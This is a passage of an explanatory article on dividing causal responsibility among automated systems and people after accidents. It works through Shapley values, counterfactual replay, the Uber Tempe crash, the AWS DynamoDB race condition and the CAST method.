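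The probability of a collision would have been 12% if both cars had braked, 60% if only the second had, and 20% if only the first had. The first car's decision not to brake therefore adds either 48 or 80 percentage points, depending on which decision is counted first, and its Shapley value is 0.64. The second car's decision adds 8 or 40 points, for a value of 0.24. The total is 0.88 because the 12% risk would have remained even if both cars had braked. This sensibly excludes the risk from the ice from the cars' shares. The first car gets the larger value because its braking would have been more likely to prevent the collision.

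Such a calculation is easy to misread. It divides the effect of changing one decision. In their 2024 paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulate sepsis treatment in which an AI recommends one of eight treatments each round and a clinician can override it. For one failed case, they estimate that treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. About 54% of that effect comes through changes in the patient's condition, and the rest comes through the different choices that the AI and the clinician would have made afterwards.

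The researchers tested 8,728 alternative actions with large effects. They measured the effect through the AI's later choices and the effect through the clinician's later choices separately, and the sum differed from the joint effect by as much as 95%. Shapley values always add up to the joint effect because the formula guarantees it, so this agreement is not evidence that the division is right.

The researchers suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's responses might bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10. The other 26.5% represents choices the AI would have made in the imagined case, not its share of the actual failure. That share might be much larger, because the clinician was following the AI's recommendation.

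Other measures are based on how much one agent restricts another's options. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, consider a robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path. They count how many of the pedestrian's possible moves would avoid a collision, and compare this with the number if the robot had done what people normally expect. An agent that makes the expected move scores zero, so the score depends heavily on which move counts as expected. A car that drives towards a pedestrian at a constant speed has no causal responsibility if cars are expected to keep a constant speed, but may have a lot if they are expected to slow down for people ahead.

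The measure also misses overdetermination, because if two agents block the same moves, removing only one leaves those moves blocked. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, therefore score groups as well as individuals. They rank agents in tiers, placing those that restrict someone alone or in a minimal group above those that only add to an existing restriction. In a simulation of a robot among seven pedestrians, the individual scores showed the robot restricting three, while the group scores showed it restricting all seven.

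The tiers closely matched rankings based on Shapley values, with correlations of at least 0.93, where 1 means identical. The tiers may also take less computing, because exact Shapley values for k agents require 2^k imagined scenarios, or more than a million for 20 agents. The researchers suggest using Shapley values afterwards to distribute penalties. However, their simulations are simple, with agents moving on a grid where the expected move is always to stand still.

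### When a person shares the controls

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares two ways for a driver and an automated system to share the steering. In traded control, the driver takes over completely by turning the wheel, so only one of them steers at any moment. In haptic shared control, both apply force to the wheel continuously.

Investigators can usually tell whose action moved the car under traded control, but not under haptic control, where the force each party applied is a poor measure of its contribution. Suppose the driver pulls left with 3 newton-meters of torque and the automation with 2, and it takes 4 to leave the lane. Neither could have done it alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2, although the driver supplied 60% of the torque. If 2.5 newton-meters had been enough, the driver's torque alone would have sufficed and the automation's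 would not, so the driver's share would be 1 and the automation's 0.

People's judgments of responsibility also depend on other considerations. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews studies of this. Zhai and colleagues found that people assign less responsibility to humans as automation increases, partly because the humans seem to have less control. But in another study, participants held occupants of fully automated cars responsible even though the occupants had no direct control, partly because participants expected them to foresee harm. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes disproportionate blame for an automated system's failure. If ordinary judgments include such expectations, a measure that agrees with them may reflect more than causal contribution.

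### What the numbers are good for

The degree of responsibility is the more useful measure for repairs. Chockler and Halpern note that a component with a degree of 1 is critical, while a degree of 1/3 means that the system could tolerate two simultaneous failures. Alechina and colleagues suggest that a team with limited resources should first investigate the agents most responsible for a failed plan, and might reassign those agents' tasks.

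The Shapley value can mislead an engineer. If there had been two failed backstops instead of three, each would have a value of 1/2, the same as each of the two sufficient commands. Yet fixing either backstop would have prevented the crash, while blocking only one command would not have. The degree of responsibility reflects this difference, since it is 1 for each backstop and 1/2 for each command.

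Insurers, by contrast, have a fixed bill to divide, and juries that must assign percentages have the same problem. Three degrees of 1 would count the same crash three times. Dividing each degree by the total would correct this, but the results would no longer show which factors were decisive. The Shapley value is better suited because its shares always add up to the full amount.

Shares may also improve incentives. Mu and Najib show how to compute stable strategies for agents that weigh their expected rewards against the responsibility they would bear. A car might then make a slightly longer journey to reduce its share of responsibility for any collision. But a badly chosen measure can let an operator reduce its car's share by fitting worse tires. In Mu and Najib's example, the second car's value is 0.24, but the same calculation would give each car 0.48 if the second could stop as well as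 the first.

Investigators can fix this by treating the choice of tires as one of the operator's decisions. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem in the degree of responsibility. An assassin who poisons a drink has a degree of 1, but one who would have tried again after failing has only 1/2, because the investigator must also rule out the second attempt. A program that automatically resends harmful commands would likewise get a lower degree. The researchers' revised measure does not lower an agent's degree because of what that agent would have done next, so both assassins get 1.

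### Which objections the measures can meet

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) warns that the Shapley value may give more blame to whichever agent contributes more to a shared task, so it matters what the calculation divides. Dividing the team's output will give the busiest agent a large share, whereas if the calculation divides the harm caused by departures from proper behavior, work that an agent did properly adds nothing to its share.

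The objection that shares depend on how investigators divide up the machinery is harder to answer. Each of the three backstops had a Shapley value of 1/3. Suppose that the emergency brake consists of two modules and that both failed, so the brake still did nothing and the car still crashed. If either module alone could have stopped the car, the four backstops get 1/4 each, and the brake's total rises to 1/2. If the brake needed both modules to work, each module gets 1/12, and the brake's total falls to 1/6.

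Investigators can limit this problem by calculating shares for companies instead of modules. A company that made both modules then gets 1/3 however its engineers arranged the software. Triantafyllou and colleagues use a baseline version of the degree of responsibility that is also calculated by agent, and it gives the company 1 even when the brake needed both modules. But if two suppliers made the modules, investigators could reasonably treat the modules as one brake or as two products, and that choice would affect the other companies' shares. A fixed rule about what counts as a unit would stop companies from choosing the most favorable division after an accident, but it would not show that the shares were correct.

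Neither measure can establish which system is responsible for an interaction effect. In the two-program example, the errors would have cost $30,000 separately but cost $90,000 together. The Shapley value divides the extra $60,000 equally. Dividing it in proportion to the harm each program would have done alone would instead assign $30,000 of the total to A and $60,000 to B.

The proportional rule violates contribution monotonicity. Suppose that B's error alone would have cost $30,000 and the two errors together $100,000. A would still add $10,000 if it came first and $70,000 if it came second, but the proportional rule would reduce its share to $25,000, while the Shapley value would keep it at $40,000. This is a reason to prefer the Shapley value if A's share should depend only on what A adds. An insurer could reasonably reject that condition and argue that the program that is more dangerous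 by itself should be assigned more of the loss from the interaction. Even complete logs from both programs could not settle that disagreement.

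## How do investigators test what would have happened otherwise?

The but-for test, the degree of responsibility and the Shapley value all depend on what would have happened under different conditions, such as whether a car would have stopped if its software had braked earlier. Recorders can't capture this, so investigators work it out with arithmetic, track tests, simulations or a replay, in which they run the recorded event again with one thing changed.

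### The three steps

Judea Pearl, who developed the definition of actual cause with Halpern, divides a counterfactual test into three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction. The investigator infers the actual conditions from the evidence, changes one thing, and then predicts what would have happened under otherwise identical conditions.

Suppose a car traveling at 20 meters per second (about 45 mph) starts to brake 25 meters from a stopped truck and hits it at 10 meters per second. To test whether braking half a second earlier would have prevented the crash, investigators can first calculate the car's deceleration from v² = u² − 2ad, where u is the speed when braking starts, v the speed at impact, a the deceleration and d the braking distance. This gives 6 meters per second squared, so the road was probably damp. Braking half a second earlier would have added 10 meters, for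 a total of 35. At the same deceleration the car needs 33.3 meters to stop, so it would have stopped with less than 2 meters to spare.

Investigators can easily skip the first step. An investigator who assumed a dry-road deceleration of 8 meters per second squared would find that the car needed only 25 meters to stop, and so should have stopped even without braking earlier. The evidence may also fit a range of conditions. If the impact speed was between 9 and 11 meters per second, the car needed between 31 and 36 meters to stop, and earlier braking might or might not have prevented the crash.

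Investigators can replay recorded sensor data through altered software, but only until that software brakes or steers differently than the car did in the accident. From then on, the car would have been in a different position from the one where the camera recorded the road. Investigators then need a simulator to generate what the sensors would have picked up, and they have to make assumptions about how other people would have reacted.

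### Software with random outputs

Some software behaves differently each time it runs. A language model usually picks each word partly by chance, and a driving program may choose at random which possible paths to examine. If an investigator removes a suspect instruction, runs the program once and sees no accident, the removal may have prevented the accident, or the program's random choices may have come out differently.

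One solution is to hold the randomness fixed. Programs usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If the log contains the seed, the inputs and the software version, the investigator can check that an unchanged replay reproduces the accident, then replay it with the change being tested. But if the altered program makes one extra random choice early on, every later choice may get a different number from the one it got in the accident. Designers can avoid this by giving each decision its own seed.

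Without a recorded seed, investigators have to run both versions of the program many times. Suppose the original crashes in 70 of 100 runs and the altered version in 20 of 100. Because the accident did happen, only the 70 cases in which the original crashes are relevant. If the altered version's 20 crashes all fall among those 70, the change prevents 50 of them, or 71%. If they all fall among the 30 cases in which the original doesn't crash, the change prevents all 70. The chance that the change would have prevented the accident is therefore between 71% and 100%, and not necessarily 80%, the share of all runs in which the altered version doesn't crash.

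Even the lower figure would meet the ATSB's 66% threshold, but it is unreliable because, with only 100 runs, either crash rate could easily be off by 8 percentage points. If the log contains some of the program's intermediate outputs, investigators can narrow the range by discarding runs of the original that do not match them. Teams of language-model agents are even harder to replay, because one changed message can alter all the later ones.

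### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added an experimental driving system. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from that system's log:

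| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Will stay still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Will stay still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Will travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the last two predictions |
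| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Will stay still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room to steer around it; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert and gradual slowdown begin |

The sensors detected the woman early enough. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber trained its human operators to expect such crossings, though, and its vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times.

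Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay applied when avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 meters per second squared, or a deceleration that increased faster than 5 meters per second cubed. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within those limits could still prevent the collision after one second, the car would brake. Otherwise it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

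The operator was supposed to be watching the road. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. About five months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car.

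Volvo's own collision warning and emergency brake were another possible safeguard. They worked when a person drove the car but switched off automatically when Uber's computer took over. The companies considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause. It said contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

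### Simulations of the Tempe crash

Volvo simulated what its warning and emergency brake would have done. It used the car's known position and speed and tried 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and crossing angle. In the simulation, the driver did nothing, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brake activated 1.4 seconds before. The car missed the woman in 17 of the 20 variations, because it slowed enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

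The system did not necessarily have an 85% chance of preventing the crash, because Volvo chose the variations to cover a range of possible movements and the NTSB does not report how likely each one was. The simulation also assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the woman walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The results are hard to reconcile with the limits the NTSB gives for Volvo's system, which could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians and cyclists at up to 43 mph and reduce the car's speed by at most 30 mph. The car was going slightly faster than 43 mph when the brake would have activated, so slowing to below 10 mph would have required a reduction of more than 30 mph.

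Volvo also had an interest in the result, so independent tests are valuable. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, drove a standard XC90 of the same model year at the Tempe car's speed towards a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The emergency brake either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the impact speed. This is fairly convincing evidence that an active Volvo system would at least have made the crash less severe.

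Uber could not have left Volvo's system on without other changes. After the crash, it moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands. The realistic counterfactual is therefore that Uber did this work before testing on public roads.

Uber simulated the crash using its software from September 2018. The new version recognized the pedestrian 88 meters away, started braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact, and avoided her. This suggests the later software could have prevented the crash, but Uber had changed many things by then, so the simulation cannot show which fault mattered.

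Removing the one-second delay alone would probably have changed little. When the delay began, the car could no longer avoid the woman within Uber's braking limits, so without it the software would presumably have gone straight to the alert and gradual slowdown. If Uber had kept the delay but allowed hard braking to soften an impact, the brakes would have had only 0.2 seconds to work.

After the crash, Uber made both changes and also let braking build up four times as fast. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that, with all three changes, the car would have hit the woman at a little over 20 mph instead of 39. An investigator who tested the changes one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

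### How speed affects the result of braking

Investigators can sometimes answer a counterfactual question without a simulator. After the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB considered what difference an emergency braking system that met a new federal standard might have made. The standard, which most new cars must meet from September 2029, requires them to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds of up to 62 mph, including at night.

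The NTSB assumed a deceleration of 1 g, the acceleration due to gravity, and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to reach full force. At 62 mph a car covers about 18 feet in 0.2 seconds and needs another 128 feet to stop at 1 g. It must therefore start braking about 146 feet, or 45 meters, from the stationary vehicle.

According to the NTSB, a car traveling at 74 mph that starts braking at the same point still hits the vehicle at about 39 mph. An extra 12 mph at the start makes this much difference at impact because braking over a fixed distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed. If the distance is just enough to stop a car from 62 mph, a car braking from 74 mph is still going √(74² − 62²), or about 40 mph, at the end. The small difference from the NTSB's figure probably comes from how the NTSB treated the first 0.2 seconds.

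Even so, braking could have greatly reduced the risk to the people in the stationary car. The NTSB cites a study by Doecke and colleagues that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

The calculation depends heavily on when the brake activates. At 62 mph, 146 feet is 1.6 seconds of travel. If a car at 74 mph also started braking 1.6 seconds away, it would have 174 feet and would hit at about 30 mph. But the standard does not require either result. Between 62 and about 90 mph, it requires the brake to activate before impact but sets no minimum reduction in speed, so a car that braked at the last moment could comply. The NTSB therefore called the potential benefit in the San Antonio crash speculative.

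### The choice of comparison

In that calculation, the NTSB compared the Fords with cars built to a later standard, and not with Fords whose brakes worked as their designers intended. Different comparisons can give different answers even when everyone agrees about the facts. In Tempe, investigators could compare Uber's driving system with any of four alternatives:

| Alternative to Uber's system | Likely result |
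|---|---|
| No such system | A person drives and Volvo's systems are on, so the crash becomes much less likely |
| The system working as specified | Unclear, because it depends on whether the specification includes recognizing pedestrians reliably |
| A system as good as Volvo's emergency brake | The car misses the woman in 17 of Volvo's 20 variations |
| A careful human driver | The driver probably avoids the woman or hits her more slowly |

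The first comparison changes two things, because removing Uber's system also turns Volvo's on. A safer result would not show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

The second comparison is suited to finding a malfunction, but Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The delay and the lack of hard braking were both part of its design, so a car that followed its specification would have behaved the same way.

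To compare the outcome with what an attentive human driver could have done, the NTSB started from the point where the car left a curve, 3.9 seconds and about 243 feet before the impact. It calculated that such a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. This limit seems too strict, because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the time needed to stop from the time until impact, and a braking car covers less ground than one moving at a steady speed for the same time. By the NTSB's own figures for distance and road friction, the driver would have had about 2.6 seconds, which strengthens its conclusion that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time.

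Waymo defended its car after the Santa Monica collision by comparing it with a model of a human driver. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo said its peer-reviewed model showed that an attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

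The disagreement is largely about what counts as the same situation. Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety expert, believes a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and never needed a panic stop, or would have taken another route (Axios, *Robot vs. human*, 2026). His *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* quotes NHTSA's description of the scene, which included other children and a crossing guard. Waymo's model appears to introduce the human driver only when the child emerges, with the approach speed already set.

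That speed may have determined whether the car hit the child. Braking reduced the square of the car's speed by 17² − 6², or 253, which is enough to stop a car from about 16 mph. A slightly slower car braking just as hard from the same point might therefore not have hit the child. This calculation relies on Waymo's rounded speeds and assumes that the child would have been in the same place when a slower car arrived. It does not show that 17 mph was careless, but it does show that a comparison that holds the approach speed fixed can miss a change that might have prevented the collision.

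Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, called on Waymo to release the video so people could see what the child was doing before she emerged (Axios). NHTSA said it would investigate whether the car had been cautious enough for a school zone. The Teamsters union wanted California to suspend Waymo's permit. Leonora Camner, a local parent and street-safety advocate, defended the cars, arguing that distracted and speeding human drivers are the most persistent threat to children (Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*).

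Camner and Koopman compare Waymo's car with different drivers. Typical drivers may well be worse than the car on that street, while a very careful driver would have done better. Both comparisons are useful for deciding whether robotaxis should drive near schools, but neither shows which of the car's decisions caused this collision.

### Finding candidate causes in a recording

All of these tests begin with someone choosing what to change. A recording may contain thousands of messages between software modules, so researchers have tried to automate the search for likely causes. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that does this for recordings of simulated crashes, and tests it on Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

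ACAV first cuts out the parts of a recording that seem irrelevant, such as a stretch with no junctions or other vehicles nearby. In tests this removed 62% of the recording before the crash and kept 94% of the frames that the researchers considered critical. The program then uses rules based on California's traffic laws and driver handbook to flag risky moments, and checks each one for errors in a fixed order:

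1. Did the software wrongly treat the other vehicle as safe to ignore?
2. Was the car's plan safe for the path it predicted for the other vehicle, but not for the path that vehicle actually took?
3. Did it choose the wrong maneuver, such as overtaking at a junction?
4. Did it plan an unsafe speed?
5. Did the car fail to follow a safe plan, for example because it skidded?

The second check works because the rest of the recording shows where the other vehicle went. In one example, Apollo's car wrongly predicted one vehicle's path and then overtook another at a junction. By the time it corrected the prediction and decided to yield, it was going 39 km/h and was less than 14 meters from the first vehicle. ACAV reported the wrong prediction, the improper overtaking, poor speed planning and skidding. To stop in 14 meters, the car would have had to brake at about 4 meters per second squared, which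 is easy on a dry road, so the slippery surface may have mattered as much as the software's errors.

ACAV found at least one such error in 103 of 110 crash recordings. The other seven crashes were minor scrapes. ACAV reported loss of control in all 103 because every simulated crash took place in rain or snow, so this label does not help investigators tell the crashes apart.

A second test used 1,206 crashes of Apollo versions in which the researchers had planted faults. ACAV identified the right kind of error in 96.44% of crashes with a prediction fault and 85.73% of those with a planning fault. When ACAV found several errors in a crash, the researchers counted one as the main cause if it lasted much longer than the others. This rule may suit planted faults that persist throughout a run, but a real crash can result from one bad command that lasts a fraction of a second.

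Sun and colleagues acknowledge that planted faults do not reflect real ones and that ACAV may work poorly when another vehicle hits the car from behind. They applied ACAV to another driving system, Autoware, where it could not detect two of the five kinds of error because Autoware's messages lacked the necessary fields.

The larger limitation is that ACAV does not correct an error and run the crash again. It can show that a prediction was wrong, but not that a correct one would have prevented the collision, so investigators should treat the errors it finds as candidates to test in a replay. It would also probably miss a disabled backup like Volvo's emergency brake in the Tempe crash, because a system that is switched off sends no messages to analyze.

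## What if each system worked as designed but they disrupted one another?

Searching a recording for errors works only if at least one system made an error. On the night of 19 October 2025, programs at the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS) each followed their instructions but together left a major database service without an internet address. The disruption lasted more than 14 hours and affected Slack, Snapchat and many other services.

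### How the address disappeared

AWS's customers and many of its own services store data in the database, DynamoDB. To connect, a program looks up DynamoDB's name in DNS, the internet's directory. DNS returns the numerical addresses of load balancers, which spread requests across servers. AWS constantly adds and removes load balancers, so it automated the DNS updates.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two kinds of program involved. The DNS Planner writes plans that list the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. Three DNS Enactors apply the plans, each running independently in a separate group of data centers so that the others can continue if one fails.

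An Enactor picked up the latest plan and checked once that it was newer than the last one applied. It then worked through a list of endpoints, the names that customers connect to, and updated each in turn. When it had finished, it deleted any plans much older than its own. Shortly before 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, this routine went wrong:

1. One Enactor checked its plan and began applying it, but unusually long delays held it up.
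2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took one of the newer plans, quickly applied it to every endpoint and started its clean-up.
4. At the same moment, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but was now out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan because it was many generations behind. That plan was now in use, so the endpoint lost all its addresses.

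The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, and engineers had to repair the record by hand.

AWS calls this a latent race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes act in a particular order. The Enactor's design can fairly be called defective because it relied on an old check, but an engineer who tested one Enactor alone would have seen it work correctly. AWS ran several Enactors for reliability, and the failure required at least two, because one deleted the plan that another was applying.

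### How the failure spread

Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., and customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40. AWS needed almost 12 more hours to get its other services working normally.

The first problem was with EC2, which rents out virtual servers. A management program holds a lease on each physical machine and has to renew it through DynamoDB every few minutes. While the database was unreachable, leases gradually expired, and EC2 could not start new virtual servers on machines without one. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew so many leases that its attempts timed out. It put them back in the queue, which made the overload worse. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the program's host machines, and by 5:28 every machine had a lease.

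New servers could then start, but the program that sends them their network settings had a large backlog. The health-check system for load balancers put some of these servers into service before their settings arrived. Checks failed on equipment that was working, then passed, then failed again, so the system kept removing equipment and putting it back. The extra work slowed the checks, and an automatic safeguard responded by taking more capacity out of service. Engineers switched the safeguard off at 9:36 a.m., which resolved the connection errors.

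A safeguard in AWS's customer support site failed in a similar way. AWS had designed the site to bypass an account-data system if that system did not respond successfully. During the outage, the system responded with invalid data, so the site did not bypass it and locked out legitimate customers.

Outsiders could confirm only part of AWS's account. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, reports data loss at the edge of AWS's Virginia network from 11:49 p.m., followed about an hour later by connections that timed out. During the outage, ThousandEyes had said that it saw no network events at the same time as the failures, so its reading of the data changed. Its measurements indicate that the fault was inside AWS, but only AWS has described what the two Enactors did. That description is credible because it is detailed and rather unflattering to AWS, though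 it does not explain what delayed the first Enactor.

### Which step was the cause?

Many engineers joked that "it's always DNS". InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes Yan Cui, a cloud specialist, who replied that the DNS failure was only the first symptom and that the race condition was the root cause. That is closer, but a race condition consists of several steps, and more than one passes the but-for test. The results below are inferences from AWS's description:

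| Change | Empty address record | Nearly three hours without DynamoDB | Load balancer errors the next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first Enactor is not delayed | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Enactors repeat the age check before each update | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| The clean-up never deletes a plan in use | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| The automation can repair an empty record | Still happens | Probably avoided | Probably avoided |
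| The lease program renews leases in small batches | Still happens | Still happens | Possibly avoided |
| Health checks wait for network settings | Still happens | Still happens | Probably avoided |

Any one of the first three changes would have prevented the whole outage, because the race needed all three conditions. Nothing else was about to empty the record, so there was no preemption and the plain but-for test is enough. The other three changes matter only in explaining why the outage lasted so long or spread so far. For a customer who needed new servers at 4 a.m., the lease program's overload was as much a cause as the missing address.

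The test does not distinguish the delay, which happened that night, from the single check and the careless clean-up, which were already in the design. An engineer would sensibly fix the design, because some delay was bound to happen again. The question of whose share should include the effect of the interaction has no purely technical answer, but nobody had to settle it here because AWS owned all the programs.

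### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks investigators should not start from a chain of events. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a matter of control. Designers identify constraints, conditions that must always hold, and create controls to enforce them. In a chemical reactor, for instance, the water valve may have to be open whenever the catalyst valve is open. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a constraint, which can happen even if no component breaks.

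The controls form a hierarchy, from legislators and regulators through company managers to operators and software. Control may fail because nobody set the constraint, because a controller gave an unsafe command, because the level below did not carry out a safe one, or because feedback was missing or wrong. At Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, operators commanded a valve to move and the display indicated that it had. The valve had not moved, but the display showed only that it had received power.

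Leveson also discusses two US Air Force F-15s that shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994. The jets' pilots were using new jam-resistant radios that could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones, although an investigator who tested each radio would have found nothing wrong. The pilots could have used an older radio technology, but nobody had told them to.

### Applying CAST to the outage

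Leveson's method for investigating accidents is called CAST. Joel Parker Henderson's *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a software developer's summary of her handbook, sets out five steps. AWS's account is detailed enough to sketch how these steps would apply.

First, the analyst collects basic information, including the boundary of the system, the loss, the hazard and the constraints. If the boundary includes only DynamoDB's address system, the outage lasted less than three hours, and the analyst does not have to explain the other 12 hours. An obvious constraint is that an endpoint in use must always have a working address, but nothing in the automation enforced this.

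In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure. The Planner supplies plans to the Enactors, the Enactors change the directory, and engineers and managers oversee both. The drawing would show a gap in the feedback. An Enactor could block another from updating the same endpoint at the same time, but after its initial check it received no signal that a newer plan had taken effect.

The third step examines why each component acted as it did, given the information it had:

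| Component | Harmful action | Information it used | Why this usually works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed Enactor | Replaced a new plan with an old one | An age check made before the delay | Updates normally finish quickly |
| Clean-up | Deleted the plan in use | The plan's age | Very old plans are normally out of use |
| Lease program | Overloaded itself with repeated attempts | Which machines lacked a lease | A second attempt often succeeds after a brief fault |
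| Health checks | Removed working equipment | Failed checks involving new servers | Equipment that fails a check is usually faulty |

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for weaknesses that affect the whole structure, such as poor coordination, cost pressure or changes over time. The table shows one such weakness. Each program used a rule that works in normal conditions or after a short fault, and a long fault caused several of these rules to fail together. AWS also mentions that it had recently launched an additional type of endpoint, and an analyst would ask whether this had given the Enactors more work and made delays more likely. AWS's account does not cover management decisions, budgets or earlier near misses, so many of the questions in this step would remain unanswered.

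Finally, the analyst recommends changes, assigns someone to make them and arranges to check whether they worked. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove, test how the lease program recovers, and slow incoming work when queues grow. Although AWS calls the race condition the "root cause", most of these repairs address the failures that followed it. The published list gives no deadlines and no way for customers to check whether the repairs worked.

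### A list without a ranking

Critics of this kind of analysis usually complain that it produces a long list of factors without ranking them. An analyst can nearly always add another, because every program has a designer, a manager and a budget behind it. Readers may be unable to tell the decisive factors from the trivial ones.

Leveson replies that ranking causes is the wrong aim. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warn of "root cause seduction", in which people fix one symptom, feel in control and then have the same accident again. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson argues that the best models go beyond blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved. CAST does assign priorities, but to recommendations rather than causes. A factor that contributed little this time may deserve attention first because it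 is cheap to fix or likely to cause something worse.

This answer is useful to AWS's engineers, but it does not help an insurer divide a bill, and analysts must still check whether a factor made any difference. Analysts using CAST also learn to be suspicious of phrases such as "if only", because they suggest hindsight bias. This is sound advice for judging people, who did not know what was coming, but every but-for test is an "if only" statement. Investigators can treat CAST's factors as candidates to test, as they can the errors that ACAV flags.

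A list of factors would be of limited use if it depended mostly on who wrote it. In one test, 30 expert analysts spent 180 hours in total using CAST and two rival methods, AcciMap and AcciNet. Agreement between analysts was weak to moderate for all three methods, though significantly better for CAST. A comparison of four published analyses of the Sewol, a South Korean ferry that sank in 2014, found a 65% overlap between the factors in two analyses based on Leveson's model and a 38% overlap between two that used AcciMap. Between the two methods, the overlap was as low as 8%. These percentages could easily have been different, since they come from one accident and two analyses per method, but an 8% overlap suggests that the choice of method can matter more than the choice of analyst.

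Analysts agree more when they choose from a fixed list. In a study of accidents in Oman's air force, raters using a standard classification of human error agreed between 65% and 100% of the time, depending on the category. Some of that agreement is due to chance, and a fixed list can also increase agreement by causing analysts to miss the same things. None of these studies could measure whether the analysts were right.

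### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when it suddenly pitched nose down. The movement threw people who were not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The ATSB's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), attributes the accident to a faulty sensor unit combined with a weakness in the flight-control software.

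The aircraft had three units that measured the angle at which the wings met the air. If that angle is too high, the wings can lose lift, so the flight-control computers lower the nose. The computers normally averaged the readings from units 1 and 2 and used all three to detect errors. If unit 1 or 2 suddenly disagreed with the others, the computers used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next readings.

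Unit 1 began sending brief false readings, or spikes, without marking them as invalid. The computers filtered out almost all of them. But one spike started the 1.2-second wait and another was present when it ended, so the computers accepted a reading of 50.6 degrees. They averaged this with the normal reading from unit 2, got 26 degrees, and pushed the nose down. A larger error might have done less harm, because above 30 degrees the computers would have changed mode and turned off one of the two functions that lowered the nose.

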